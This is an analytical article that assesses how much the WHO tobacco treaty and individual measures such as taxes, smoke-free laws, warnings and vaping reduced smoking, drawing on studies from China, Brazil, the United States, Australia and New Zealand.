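| Smoke-free places | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | 5 years |
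| Pack warnings | Cover at least 30% of the main faces of the pack, and preferably 50%; pictures are optional | 3 years |
| Advertising | Ban it, or at least ban misleading advertising and require health warnings on the rest | 5 years |

The treaty has no mechanism for enforcing these deadlines. Instead, since 2008 the WHO has published scores for six measures, under the name MPOWER: monitor tobacco use, protect people from smoke, offer help with quitting, warn of the dangers, enforce advertising bans, and raise taxes. To score smoke-free laws, its staff count how many of eight kinds of indoor public place must by law be completely smoke-free, without even a separate smoking room. A country gets the lowest score if its laws cover no more than two of them, and the highest if they cover all eight.

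A country gets the top score for taxes if they make up at least 75% of the price of the best-selling brand. This can mislead, because a country where tax is 75% of a $1 pack outscores one where it is 70% of a $10 pack, although the $10 price surely deters more people. According to WHO (2025), four countries have reached the top level on every measure, while 40 have not reached it on any.

### Which laws followed

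Hiilamo and Glantz compared countries' laws before the treaty with those in 2018 or 2019. For the earlier laws, they relied mostly on the tobacco industry's own records of regulation around the world.

| Measure | Countries with it, 1997–99 | Countries with it, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Large picture warnings | 0% | 58% |
| Ban on advertising where tobacco is sold | 12% | 51% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% |
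| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% |
| Taxes at least 75% of the price | 13% | 20% |

Some of these laws would have been passed without the treaty, so researchers tested whether countries that ratified it earlier were more likely to have each law. For each extra year since ratification, the odds of a smoking ban in pubs were 13% higher, and the odds of picture warnings were 17% higher. Over ten years, 13% a year multiplies the odds by 3.4, which would raise a country's chance of having a pub smoking ban from 20% to 46%.

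Governments that were keen on tobacco control may have ratified the treaty sooner. Hiilamo and Glantz adjusted for each country's earlier laws, income and state capacity, but could not measure how keen its government was.

Taxes did not follow the same pattern. Countries that ratified earlier were, if anything, less likely to have high taxes, though chance could explain the difference. Hiilamo and Glantz suggest that governments concentrated on the duties the treaty defines clearly. They also point out that finance ministries set taxes and often have closer contacts with the industry than health ministries do. The treaty therefore seems to have had the least effect on taxes, the measure with the strongest evidence.

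### No change in world consumption

In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) studied cigarette consumption using production, trade and sales figures they had gathered for 1970 to 2015. The figures covered 71 countries, which account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, so they tested whether it fell faster after 2003.

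They began with an interrupted time series of the yearly change in consumption, and found no significant break. Their best estimate was that the decline was slower than the old trend predicted by 24 cigarettes per adult a year, with a margin of error from 1 faster to 49 slower. But the old trend assumes that the decline would have kept accelerating. The published coefficients imply that consumption was falling by about 31 cigarettes per adult a year in 2003, and that without a treaty it would have been falling by nearly 50 a year by 2014. A decline that continued at its 2003 pace would therefore look like a slowdown.

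Their other method forecast each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008 the average adult was smoking about 150 cigarettes a year more than forecast, well within the margin of error of 364 either way. Figures in *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* (Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues, 2019) imply that adults in the 20 largest markets smoked about 1,350 cigarettes each in 2010. The treaty could therefore have cut consumption by a fifth without this method detecting it.

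Rich and poor countries appeared to move in opposite directions. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, and adults in poorer countries over 500 more. The treaty is unlikely to have caused a difference of 1,000, and the forecasts were probably wrong. Adults smoked an average of 1,235 cigarettes in the United States in 2010 and 1,067 in France, so for the treaty to explain the gap, consumption would have had to nearly double without it. The rich group also includes the United States, which never ratified the treaty. The time series showed no significant change for rich countries as a group, but a faster decline in Europe.

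Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies responded to strict rules in rich countries by moving their marketing to poorer ones. Some companies may have done this, but it can't explain much of the rise in China, where state-owned companies supply most of the market. China accounted for about half of the cigarettes smoked in the 20 largest markets in 2010. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes easier to afford, are a simpler explanation.

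### Twenty-four million fewer young smokers

*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) studied people aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25. It compared the ten years before each of 170 countries ratified the treaty with the ten years after. It analysed China separately.

Ten years after ratifying the treaty, these countries had an estimated 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend predicted, a reduction of 15.5%. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. An estimated 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had also quit.

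| Countries | Young people smoking, before ratification | In the year of ratification | After ratification | Estimated effect on prevalence after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except China | 13.3% | 12.5% | 11.2% | 7.5% lower |
| High-income | 24.9% | 23.1% | 20.6% | 11.5% higher |
| Low-income | 8.7% | 8.6% | 8.2% | 36.8% lower |
| Large tax rise | 18.7% | 17.6% | 14.5% | 21.8% lower |
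| Small or no tax rise | 12.6% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 7.1% lower |

The estimates for rich and low-income countries look odd beside the raw figures. In rich countries, prevalence fell by 1.8 percentage points before ratification and 2.5 points after it, yet the model's estimate implies that the decline slowed. In low-income countries, prevalence barely changed in either period. If the treaty reduced it by 37%, as estimated, smoking among young people there would have risen from under 9% to about 13% without the treaty.

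These results depend on how Paraje and colleagues extended the earlier trend. For several groups, and for the headline estimate of 24 million, they used a cubic curve, which includes a term for time cubed. Between year 10 and year 20 that term grows eightfold, so a small error in fitting the curve becomes a large error in the projection. The 7.5% fall in prevalence outside China comes from a simpler curve, so it is easier to believe.

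In the 23 countries where tax rose by at least 10 percentage points of the pack price between 2008 and 2012, the number of young smokers fell a further 2.7% below the earlier trend each year, compared with 1.2% in the other countries. Higher prices alone could explain much of that gap. If a $4 pack is half tax and sellers still receive $2, raising the tax share to 60% increases the price by 25%, to $5. With a price elasticity between −0.4 and −0.6, a common assumption for young Americans, this would reduce the number of young smokers by 9 to 13%. The effects on prevalence in the table differ by about 15 points between the two groups. Paraje and colleagues treat the tax rises partly as a sign of how hard a government was trying to reduce smoking in general.

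### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different things. The world had about 1.1 billion smokers in 2019, so 24 million fewer would be a drop of about 2%. If those 24 million young people would otherwise have smoked as much as other smokers, average consumption would have fallen by about 30 cigarettes per adult a year. The margin of error in Hoffman and colleagues' forecasts was twelve times as large. Their study is good evidence against a dramatic effect on world consumption, but it provides little evidence about a modest effect on the young.

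Their data differ too. Paraje and colleagues used prevalence estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, which draws on 3,625 national surveys and uses a statistical model to estimate prevalence for years and countries without a survey. Hoffman and colleagues had argued that such data are unsuitable for an interrupted time series because the model smooths out sudden changes. If smoking suddenly dropped by 3 percentage points in 2005, a centred five-year moving average would show it falling by 0.6 points a year from 2003 to 2007, so the decline would seem to begin before its cause. Smoothing can also make a slight change in the trend look more certain than it is, because it removes the year-to-year scatter that would normally widen the margin of error.

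Paraje and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may affect their estimates. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the 65 countries that had the most surveys. This is reassuring, but smoothing could still affect those results because even these countries have no surveys for many of the years. Sales figures are also incomplete because they exclude smuggled cigarettes, and Hoffman and colleagues left out the cheap hand-rolled beedis that many Indians smoke.

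The starting date seems to matter less. Paraje and colleagues object that Hoffman and colleagues used 2003, when only five countries had ratified the treaty. But Hoffman and colleagues also ran their analysis from the date the treaty became binding in each country, and still found no change. Hiilamo and Glantz make a fairer criticism, that this analysis did not allow for the years a government needs to turn a treaty into law. China does not explain the disagreement either, because Hoffman and colleagues also found no significant change when they excluded it. Excluding China does make the treaty look more effective in the other study, since smoking among young people there rose from 10.7% to 13.1% after ratification.

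### The treaty and the measures it recommends

*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) compared 126 countries and found that smoking fell most between 2005 and 2015 in those that had fully implemented the most measures. This is evidence that measures such as taxes and smoke-free laws reduce smoking. To credit the treaty as well, we would need to know that governments would not have adopted these measures without it. American states passed many such laws even though the United States never ratified the treaty.

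*The effect of WHO FCTC ratification and the implementation of MPOWER measures* (2025), a conference abstract partly from the business school where Paraje works, tries to fill this gap. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted blend of countries that never ratified, meant to represent what would have happened without the treaty. It estimates that the countries that joined would otherwise have had 19% more smokers aged 25 and under, or about 23 million. That is close to the earlier result, since 15.5% fewer smokers with the treaty equals 18% more without it. But very few countries never ratified, and they are a mixed group that includes Indonesia, Switzerland, Somalia and the United States. The abstract also concludes that ratification alone is not enough, because smoking fell more where governments adopted more of the measures.

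Official assessments are more favourable to the treaty. In PAHO's *First ever WHO treaty marks 20 years of saving millions of lives*, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, pointed out that the share of people using tobacco had dropped by a third since the treaty came into force. But the WHO's estimates for 2000, 2005 and 2024 imply that the share was already falling by about 2.4% a year before the treaty took effect, and fell by about 2.1% a year afterwards. This comparison gives no sign of a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one, because the 2005 figure comes from a different edition of the estimates and all the figures are smoothed.

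In 2025 the treaty's secretariat and the WHO projected that 59 parties would meet the target of cutting tobacco use by 30% between 2010 and 2025. Another 74 were reducing it more slowly, 14 were making no progress, and use was rising in 12. The rest had too few surveys to tell. Europe, where Hoffman and colleagues had found the clearest improvement, was heading for a fall of only 17%, according to *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe*.

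Publicity has also done less than the treaty's supporters hoped. *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking* covered 46 countries, 43 of them parties to the treaty, and found no overall improvement over two decades in people's knowledge of the diseases smoking causes. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *Assessing 20 Years of WHO FCTC* (2026) lists tobacco industry interference among the main obstacles to carrying out the treaty.

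### China, where the state sells the cigarettes

China ratified the treaty in October 2005, but its cigarette consumption grew by about 40% in the decade to 2013. The share of people aged 15 and over who smoke has since fallen, from 27.7% in 2015 to 23.2% in 2024. Nearly all smokers in China are men (43.9% of men smoke, compared with 1.8% of women).

A government that owns its tobacco company could in principle act faster than others, because it can raise prices and redesign packs without fighting a private industry. But it also loses money when people quit, which could slow it down, and China's record fits that better. Xiao Lin, who heads the tobacco control office at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, described that record in *吸烟率如何再降3.2个百分点？* (2026), an interview with the Beijing newspaper 新京报. More than 110 countries and regions print picture warnings on packs, while Chinese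 packs are attractive and don't name specific diseases. China still has no national smoke-free law, although more than 270 cities have their own rules, and those in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen meet the treaty's standard. About 70% of students who smoke said nobody refused to sell them cigarettes the last time they bought some.

China has moved most on price. The average price smokers paid for a pack rose 88%, from 11.6 yuan in 2015 to 21.8 yuan in 2024. At the usual adult elasticities of −0.1 to −0.3, that increase would leave 6 to 17% fewer smokers, and the actual fall was 16%. The price effect was more likely near the lower end of that range, because inflation and rising incomes made the increase easier to afford, and some of it may reflect smokers choosing more expensive brands. Xiao also credits health campaigns, local smoke-free rules and more than 2,000 clinics that help people quit.

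The government wants to cut smoking prevalence to 20% by 2030. Prevalence would have to fall by 3.2 points in six years, or 0.53 points a year, compared with 0.50 a year since 2015. Xiao still expects the target to be difficult to meet, and hopes for a national smoke-free law before 2030.

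## How much of the decline did each measure cause?

Nobody can reliably divide the fall in smoking among the measures taken against it. One American estimate is that by 2004–2012, everything people had done about smoking since the mid-1950s was preventing nearly half of the smoking deaths that would otherwise have occurred. In simulation models, price rises usually account for the largest share of policy's effect, but the models' designers choose in advance how strongly each measure affects smoking. Studies that estimate those effects from surveys produce rankings that differ from one another.

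### Why the effects are hard to separate

Suppose a tax and a smoke-free law would each cut the number of smokers by 20% on their own. If each works equally well whether or not the other is in force, together they cut the number by 36%. The measure that came first seems to account for 20 points and the other for only 16, although they are equally effective. If they reinforce each other and the total is 45%, the extra 9 points exist only because both are in force, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

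Governments also tend to tighten several measures over the same years. Wakefield, Coomber and colleagues (2014), in *Time series analysis of the impact of tobacco control policies*, found that Australian bans on advertising and displaying cigarettes in shops had grown stricter almost in step with smoke-free laws, so a statistical model could not separate their effects. They left the shop bans out of the model, partly because these did not predict smoking on their own. If the bans did have an effect, the estimated effect of smoke-free laws may include it.

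Changes in opinion make this harder still. If publicity helped bring about a tax, part of the tax's effect is also due to the publicity. A measure's effect can also depend on what came before it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a smoking ban may shift social norms more in a place with little earlier tobacco control than in one where norms have been changing for years, so an estimate from Kentucky may not hold in Italy.

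### Eight million deaths avoided

Researchers can avoid dividing up the credit by estimating the combined effect of all the measures. In *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014), Theodore Holford and colleagues did this for American deaths. They used National Health Interview Surveys from 1965 to 2009 to reconstruct the smoking histories of people born in each year from 1864 on. They combined these histories with death rates for smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked to estimate how many deaths smoking caused, then repeated the calculation with the histories Americans might have had without tobacco control.

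Holford and Clark (2012), in *Development of the Counterfactual Smoking Histories*, had built such histories by assuming that the pattern before 1955 continued. The lung cancer models that used them took quitting rates from people born between 1900 and 1904, who had lived most of their lives knowing little about the risks. Because smoking was still spreading among women, the researchers assumed that the rate at which women started smoking kept rising for those born up to 1955 and then stayed level.

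Smoking caused an estimated 17.7 million American deaths between 1964 and 2012. Tobacco control prevented an estimated 8.0 million more, or 31% of the deaths expected without it. The people who avoided an early death gained 19.6 years of life on average. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014) reports that the share of expected deaths avoided rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004–2012. The share was small at first because deaths lag decades behind changes in smoking.

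The narrow range around the 8.0 million, from 7.4 to 8.3 million, shows only how the estimate changes across the alternative histories that Holford and colleagues considered plausible. Each history leaves out tobacco control, and the estimate counts the whole difference between that history and what happened as the effect of tobacco control. That difference includes the effects of fashion, of smokers quitting because a friend fell ill, and of medical discoveries that newspapers would have reported even if Congress had never acted. The 8.0 million is therefore best read as an estimate of what the whole counter-adaptation achieved, of which laws and taxes were only a part.

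Holford and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in life expectancy at age 40 to tobacco control, for both men and women. *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012), which uses another American model, attributes only 9% of the rise in life expectancy since 1960 to tobacco control for men and 14% for women. If the 2012 figures measure life expectancy from birth, as is usual, they also include gains from fewer deaths in infancy and youth, which would make the share due to tobacco control smaller. That does not obviously explain why the share is larger for women than for men.

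### How SimSmoke divides up a decline

The most widely used method for giving each measure a share is SimSmoke, a computer model that David Levy and colleagues have adapted to more than 25 countries. It simulates a population year by year as people are born, start smoking, quit, relapse and die. Each measure has an effect size, such as a 4% cut in smoking for large picture warnings. The model applies these effects by multiplication, a rule that *Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada* sets out:

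share of smokers remaining = (1 − effect of measure 1) × (1 − effect of measure 2) × …

Multiplying the effects keeps the total from exceeding 100%, and each new measure then acts only on the smokers who remain after the others. In later years the same effects also lower the rate of starting smoking and raise the rate of quitting, so a measure's total effect grows over time.

Brazil is a good case because it introduced so much. After 1989 it more than doubled the real price of cigarettes, restricted advertising, printed graphic warnings across the whole back of the pack and expanded help with quitting. Levy, de Almeida and Szklo (2012), in *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model*, estimated what each measure would have done by 2010 if it had been the only change:

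| Measure in Brazil | Fall in smoking from this measure alone | Share of the policy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 27.1% | 48% |
| Advertising and marketing restrictions | 7.7% | 14% |
| Smoke-free laws | 7.6% | 14% |
| Help with quitting | 5.5% | 10% |
| Pack warnings | 4.4% | 8% |
| Media campaigns | 3.5% | 6% |
| Limits on sales to young people | 0.2% | Less than 1% |

The seven falls add up to 56%, but multiplying the shares of smokers who remain after each measure gives a combined fall of 45.9%. To calculate the last column, Levy and colleagues divided each fall by the sum of all seven. For price, this is 27.1 ÷ 56, or 48%.

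That 48% is price's share of the decline caused by the policies, which is smaller than the whole decline. In the model, smoking fell from 35.4% of adults in 1989 to 16.8% in 2010, and would have fallen only to 31.0% without the policies. The policies therefore account for 14.2 of the 18.6 percentage points, and price for about 37% of the whole decline.

Price has an even larger share in the American version. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* (Levy, Yuan and Li, 2018) attributes 71% of the effect of policies introduced between 1993 and 2017 to taxes, 11% to smoke-free laws and 10% to help with quitting. A measure's share depends on how much a government used it as well as on how well it works, so these figures don't mean that taxes work better in the United States than in Brazil. American cigarette warnings did not change in those years, so they account for none of the effect,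 and advertising rules changed only slightly.

In this model, policies account for about 61% of the fall in cigarette smoking among American men. Taxes account for about 71% of that policy effect, or about 43% of the fall. The model starts in 1993, when smoking among all adults had already dropped from about 42% to 26%. That earlier drop makes up about half of the whole decline to 2025, and the 71% doesn't apply to it.

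### Assumed effects

SimSmoke applies effect sizes that its designers chose in advance. For Brazil, they relied on published studies and expert advice, and adjusted some figures because most studies came from rich countries. A complete workplace smoking ban cuts smoking by 9% in the Brazilian model and 6% in the American one. For a comprehensive marketing ban, the figures are 10% and 5%.

Little direct evidence supports some of these numbers. In the year the Brazilian model appeared, Wilson and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to estimate the independent effect of either pack warnings or advertising bans. To reflect the uncertainty, Levy and colleagues tested effects 50% smaller and 50% larger for most measures, and estimated that Brazil's policies could have cut smoking by 28% to 66%.

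The estimated price effect may also be too large. A 27.1% fall after prices rose to 2.3 times their earlier level implies a price elasticity of about −0.38, stronger than the usual −0.1 to −0.3 for adults. The effect could be stronger over two decades, because higher prices discourage each new group of teenagers from smoking. But the model leaves out rising incomes, which made cigarettes easier to afford. Levy and colleagues accept that it may therefore overstate the role of taxes among poorer Brazilians.

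The main argument for the model is that its predictions come close to the surveys. It predicted that smoking among Brazilian men would fall by 47.7% between 1989 and 2008, and the surveys showed a fall of 47.1%. However, this agreement tests only the total decline. If higher prices had cut smoking by 15% and the other measures together by 36%, the combined fall would still have been 46%, but price would account for a much smaller share of it than in the model.

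The test is also not fully independent. Brazil had no suitable data on how long ago its former smokers had quit, so Levy and colleagues used Dutch figures, partly because these fitted better than American ones. The model's prediction for all men was close to the survey result, but errors for different age groups cancelled out. The model predicted a fall of 42% among men aged 18 to 24, where the surveys showed 57%, and a fall of 47% among men aged 45 to 64, where the surveys showed 38%. Levy and colleagues suggest that Brazil's warnings, which the government had tested on young people, may have worked better on them than they assumed in the model.

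A later American version of the model projected that smoking among men would fall by 12% between 2012 and 2018, but the National Health Interview Survey found a fall of 23%. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to vaping, which they had deliberately left out of the model. The difference was mainly among people under 45, which fits that explanation. But between 1998 and 2012, before vaping was common, the model closely matched one survey and overstated the fall among men by 9 points according to the National Health Interview Survey, an error nearly as large as the effect they attribute to vaping.

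### Estimates from survey data

Wakefield and colleagues estimated the effect sizes from data. They used nearly 300,000 interviews with adults in Australia's five largest cities, where smoking fell from 23.6% in January 2001 to 17.3% in June 2011. For each month they recorded the price of cigarettes relative to wages, the strength of smoke-free laws, and the amount of anti-smoking advertising on television. Together, these three factors explained 76% of the fall after February 2002. Picture warnings and sales of stop-smoking drugs had no detectable additional effect, so the researchers left them out of the final model.

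The published figures also suggest that smoke-free laws reduced smoking nearly three times as much as price did in Australia in those years. A rise of 0.06 in the smoke-free score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of 0.3 percentage points in smoking. The score rose by 0.68 over the period, which implies a fall of about 3.4 points. Cigarettes became about a quarter more expensive relative to wages, which implies a fall of about 1.2 points. In SimSmoke's estimates for Brazil and the United States, by contrast, price had a far larger effect than smoke-free laws.

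The contrast is partly real, because Australian prices rose much less than Brazilian ones. The estimated response to price was strong, with an elasticity of about −0.37. But the estimate for smoke-free laws is probably too high. It implies that the laws cut the number of smokers by about a seventh, whereas most studies of such laws elsewhere found no change in the trend. Australian states tightened their laws in steps over several years, while smoking fell gradually, so other gradual changes could have looked like an effect of the laws. The survey's response rate was only 31%, and the separate effects of price and advertising were not statistically significant in the final model.

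Television campaigns also have a larger estimated effect in survey data than in SimSmoke. *Effectiveness of tobacco control television advertising in changing tobacco use in England* estimates that they caused 0.5 percentage points of the 3.7-point fall in English smoking between 2002 and 2009, or 13.5% of it. The estimate adjusts for other tobacco policies and the cost of cigarettes, but its margin of error only just excludes no effect. In the American SimSmoke, media campaigns account for about 2% of the policy effect.

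### A comparison of 175 countries

Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, compared many more places, matching smoking prevalence in 175 countries from 2009 to 2017 with each country's WHO scores for smoke-free laws, pack warnings and advertising bans in the previous year. The scores run from 2 (weakest policy) to 5 (strongest), a range of three points. At a fall of 2.1% per point, for example, strengthening warnings from weakest to strongest reduces the number of smokers by about 6% (0.979³ = 0.938).

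| Measure | Fall in prevalence per point | Fall from weakest to strongest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-free laws | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Pack warnings | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Advertising bans | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| All three | | 13.8% |

Flor and colleagues measured price as the cost of smoking half a pack a day for a year, as a percentage of national income per person. Each extra percentage point was associated with 0.7% fewer smokers. In a country with an income of $20,000 per person, smoking half a pack a day at $5 a pack takes 4.6% of that income. Doubling the price to $10 would add another 4.6 points and cut smoking by about 3%, the same as the full move on smoke-free laws. The price would have to triple to match the full move on warnings.

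In a country with an income of $5,000 per person, the same doubling of the price would cut smoking by 12%. That is within the 7 to 19% range implied by the usual adult elasticities in other research. The 3% fall for the richer country is well below that range, so Flor and colleagues' method may understate the effect of price in richer countries.

They also estimated that if 155 countries had raised the price of a pack to at least 7.73 international dollars (a unit that adjusts for differences in the cost of living), there would have been 53 million fewer smokers by 2017. Adopting the strictest version of all three laws would have meant 49 million fewer, and doing both about 100 million fewer, or 11% of the total. A study of cigarette consumption suggests that taxes could do more. It estimated that the best tax policies could have cut world consumption by 21%, while the modest improvements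 governments made between 2014 and 2020 cut it by 3%, according to *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* (Hefler, 2024).

Flor and colleagues' estimate of governments' effect is also modest. If policies and affordability had stayed at 2008 levels, the 155 countries would have had about 30 million more smokers in 2017. That would account for roughly a third of the worldwide fall in smoking prevalence among men since 2009, and a quarter of the fall among women. The rest presumably came from earlier measures, changing customs and other factors the scores do not measure.

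Even these shares may be too high. The published equation has no term for the calendar year, so if smoking was falling worldwide for other reasons while scores were rising, its estimates of the measures' effects would include some of that decline. Governments may also pass strict laws where smoking is already unpopular. This could explain why warnings have the largest effect per point here, although researchers studying individual countries have had difficulty detecting any.

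Other weaknesses could bias the results in either direction. The smoking figures are modelled estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study, so they may miss a law's effect if the country ran no survey afterwards. The scores cover the content of each law but not its enforcement, and the prices cover only each country's best-selling brand. Flor and colleagues allowed only one year for a policy to work, which may be too short for measures that act mainly on the young.

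### The measures compared

The evidence for having caused a large share of the recent decline is strongest for price, because many separate studies support its effect and governments have raised it a great deal. Publicity and changing customs probably did more in the earlier decades, but the evidence doesn't separate their effects well enough to estimate their shares. The grades "high", "moderate" and "insufficient" in the table come from Wilson and colleagues, whose search for studies ended in January 2012. "Insufficient" means that they could not estimate the size of a measure's effect on smoking rates, not that the measure fails.

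| Measure | Typical effect | Quality of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 1–3% fewer adult smokers for each 10% rise | High | The response may be weaker where illegal cigarettes are cheap |
| Smoke-free laws | Often no change in the national trend; 1–4 points fewer smokers in workplaces with bans | Moderate | Smokers may avoid those workplaces, and tests for a sudden change can miss a slow effect |
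| Television campaigns | 0.3 points fewer smokers for four to six extra advertisements per adult a month | Moderate | The effect fades quickly when the advertising stops |
| Decades of publicity | US cigarette consumption 20–30% lower by 1975 | Not graded; weak on size | The estimate includes the policies that accompanied the publicity |
| Pack warnings | No clear fall in single-country studies; about 6% fewer smokers in Flor and colleagues | Insufficient | Every pack in a country changes at once, which leaves no comparison group |
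| Complete advertising bans | 5–7% lower consumption | Insufficient | The result depends on which years and countries researchers include |
| Plain packaging | About half a point fewer smokers in Australia | Not graded; one main estimate | Larger picture warnings became compulsory on the same day |

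## Can smoking fall faster than it did in the United States?

Smoking can fall much faster than the American average. Daily smoking in New Zealand fell by about 9% a year between 2020/21 and 2025/26, more than three times the average American pace since 1965. Much of that speed probably came from smokers switching to vapes, so New Zealanders' nicotine use has fallen far less than their smoking.

### The American pace

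If American smoking had fallen at a constant rate from 42% to 9% over sixty years, the rate would have been:

1 − (9 ÷ 42)^(1/60) = 2.5% a year

At that pace smoking halves every 27 years, but the actual pace varied. *The evolution of age-specific smoking cessation rates in the United States* gives a prevalence of 20.6% in 2009 and 13.7% in 2018. Smoking therefore fell by 1.6% a year until 2009 and by 4.4% a year from then until 2018. Since then it has fallen by nearly 6% a year, though changes to the survey in 2019 make that figure less exact.

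### The limit set by people who already smoke

Even with no new smokers, prevalence takes about 17 years to halve if 4% of smokers quit or die each year. *Monitoring the Increase in the U.S. Smoking Cessation Rate* (Méndez, Le and Warner, 2022) estimates that the share of American smokers who quit each year, after subtracting those who relapse, rose from 2.4% in 1990–1995 to 5.4% in 2014–2019. The later figure has a wide margin of error, from 3.1% to 7.6%, but a second national survey gave almost the same result.

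They used this model:

prevalence after t years = floor + (prevalence now − floor) × e^(−(quit rate + death rate) × t)

floor = new smokers each year as a share of all adults ÷ (quit rate + death rate)

At the floor, new smokers replace those who quit or die, so prevalence stops falling. The published figures imply that about 0.8% of smokers die each year. The table applies the model to the American prevalence of 9.1% in 2025. Its last column assumes that 3.4% of each new generation takes up smoking, matching the share of 18-to-24-year-olds who smoked in 2024.

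| Smokers who quit for good each year | Years to halve if nobody starts | Years to halve if 3.4% of each generation starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (the rate in 1990–1995) | 21 | 31 |
| 4.2% (2008–2013) | 14 | 17 |
| 5.4% (2014–2019) | 11 | 13 |
| 10% (illustrative) | 6 | 7 |
| 15% (illustrative) | 4 | 5 |

Few young Americans now smoke, so preventing any more from starting would shorten the decline by only about two years if smokers kept quitting at the 2014–2019 rate. Raising the quit rate to 10% would shorten it by about six years.

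Prevalence also responds slowly to changes in behaviour. It fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2013 and 2019, but Méndez and colleagues calculated that only 1.6 points came from changes in the rates of starting and quitting smoking during those years. The rest would have happened even if those rates had not changed.

In the same model, if Americans had started and quit smoking at the 2014–2019 rates from 1965 on, prevalence would have fallen from 42% to 9% in about 31 years. This suggests that about half of the sixty years was avoidable, because it was spent reaching those rates. The other half was spent waiting for addicted people to stop. Quitting was probably harder when almost every smoker had friends and colleagues who smoked, so this rough estimate may overstate how much time could have been saved.

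### How soon do measures work?

Adopting tobacco measures sooner would have helped less if they took decades to affect behaviour. *Post-policy evaluation lags of tobacco and nicotine product policies* (Aziz, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 evaluations of policies introduced since 2010 in the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Seventeen of the 21 measured outcomes within two years of the policy, and most found an improvement. Researchers usually evaluated smoke-free rules soonest, often within a year.

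These dates show when researchers measured behaviour, which may have started to change earlier. An improvement measured after 18 months may have begun in the first week, or before the policy. Some rules also take effect gradually, because shops can sell off old stock or inspectors don't enforce the rules at first.

Many of the improvements were also in outcomes other than the smoking rate, such as attempts to quit, the use of menthol cigarettes, or children's exposure to smoke in cars. Aziz and colleagues count the comparison of plain packaging in Australia and New Zealand as positive, citing lower "household tobacco consumption intensity", although it found no significant change in smoking prevalence. Other results were mixed. After Canada banned menthol cigarettes, some menthol smokers quit and others switched products. Nicotine levels in the air of New York's public housing did not fall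 after a federal smoke-free rule.

Still, the review fits other evidence that people respond quickly. Australian television campaigns lowered smoking within two months, and American cigarette consumption dropped in the year of the 1964 report. So the avoidable part of the American delay probably came more from slowness in adopting measures than from waiting for each one to work. But most single measures reduce smoking by only a few per cent, so a government that wanted a rapid fall would have had to adopt many at once.

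### Helping people who want to quit

Most American smokers already want to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that 67.7% wanted to quit in 2022 and 53.3% had tried in the past year. Only 8.8% had recently quit for at least six months, and some of them will have relapsed later. The success rate was 15.3% among people aged 18 to 24 but 5.6% among those aged 45 and over, so the remaining smokers may find it harder to quit as they get older.

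Medicines and counselling raise the chance of quitting, especially together, yet only 38.3% of people who had tried to quit used either, and about 5% used both. Among people without health insurance, 20.4% used either. VanFrank and colleagues also mention drug shortages and doctors who know little about treatment. The success rate is therefore low partly because people don't get help that already exists.

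E-cigarettes, or vapes, heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, so users inhale the drug without burning tobacco. *The underbelly of E-cigarette advertising* reports that medical reviewers at Cochrane found good evidence that e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. Tukaki's *Vaping Debate Resets* (2026) reports that a major international review reached the same conclusion.

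In one of the best-known trials, published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at British stop-smoking services to vapes or nicotine replacement, and gave both groups weekly support. After a year, 18.0% of the vaping group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group. The drawback was that 80% of those who quit smoking in the vaping group were still vaping, while only 9% of those who quit in the other group were still using nicotine replacement.

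If every American who tried to quit gained the same 8 percentage points, about 4 more smokers in every 100 would stop each year. That would raise the permanent quit rate from 5.4% to nearly 10% and cut the halving time from 13 years to about 7. This estimate is optimistic because few people who try to quit get weekly support, many already vape, and some who last a year relapse.

### New Zealand after 2018

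New Zealand comes closest to a national test of vapes. A 2018 court ruling made nicotine vapes legal to sell there, according to *Policy Debates Regarding Nicotine Vaping Products in Australia*, and the health ministry then encouraged smokers to switch. *Patterns of Use of Vaping Products among Smokers* reports that daily vaping grew from 0.9% of adults in 2015–16 to 3.2% in 2018–19. It reached 11.2% in 2025–26.

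Smoking fell sharply over the same years. The public health researcher Robert Beaglehole and colleagues looked for points where the trend changed, and found that the annual decline rose from 3.5% to 17.9% around 2018/19, a rate at which smoking halves in three and a half years. Selya defends their analysis in *New Zealand's Accelerated Decline in Smoking after Embracing E-Cigarettes*. Edwards, Ball and colleagues (2021) found large falls in smoking in every ethnic group between 2019/20 and 2020/21 in *Key findings on smoking and e-cigarette use prevalence and trends*.

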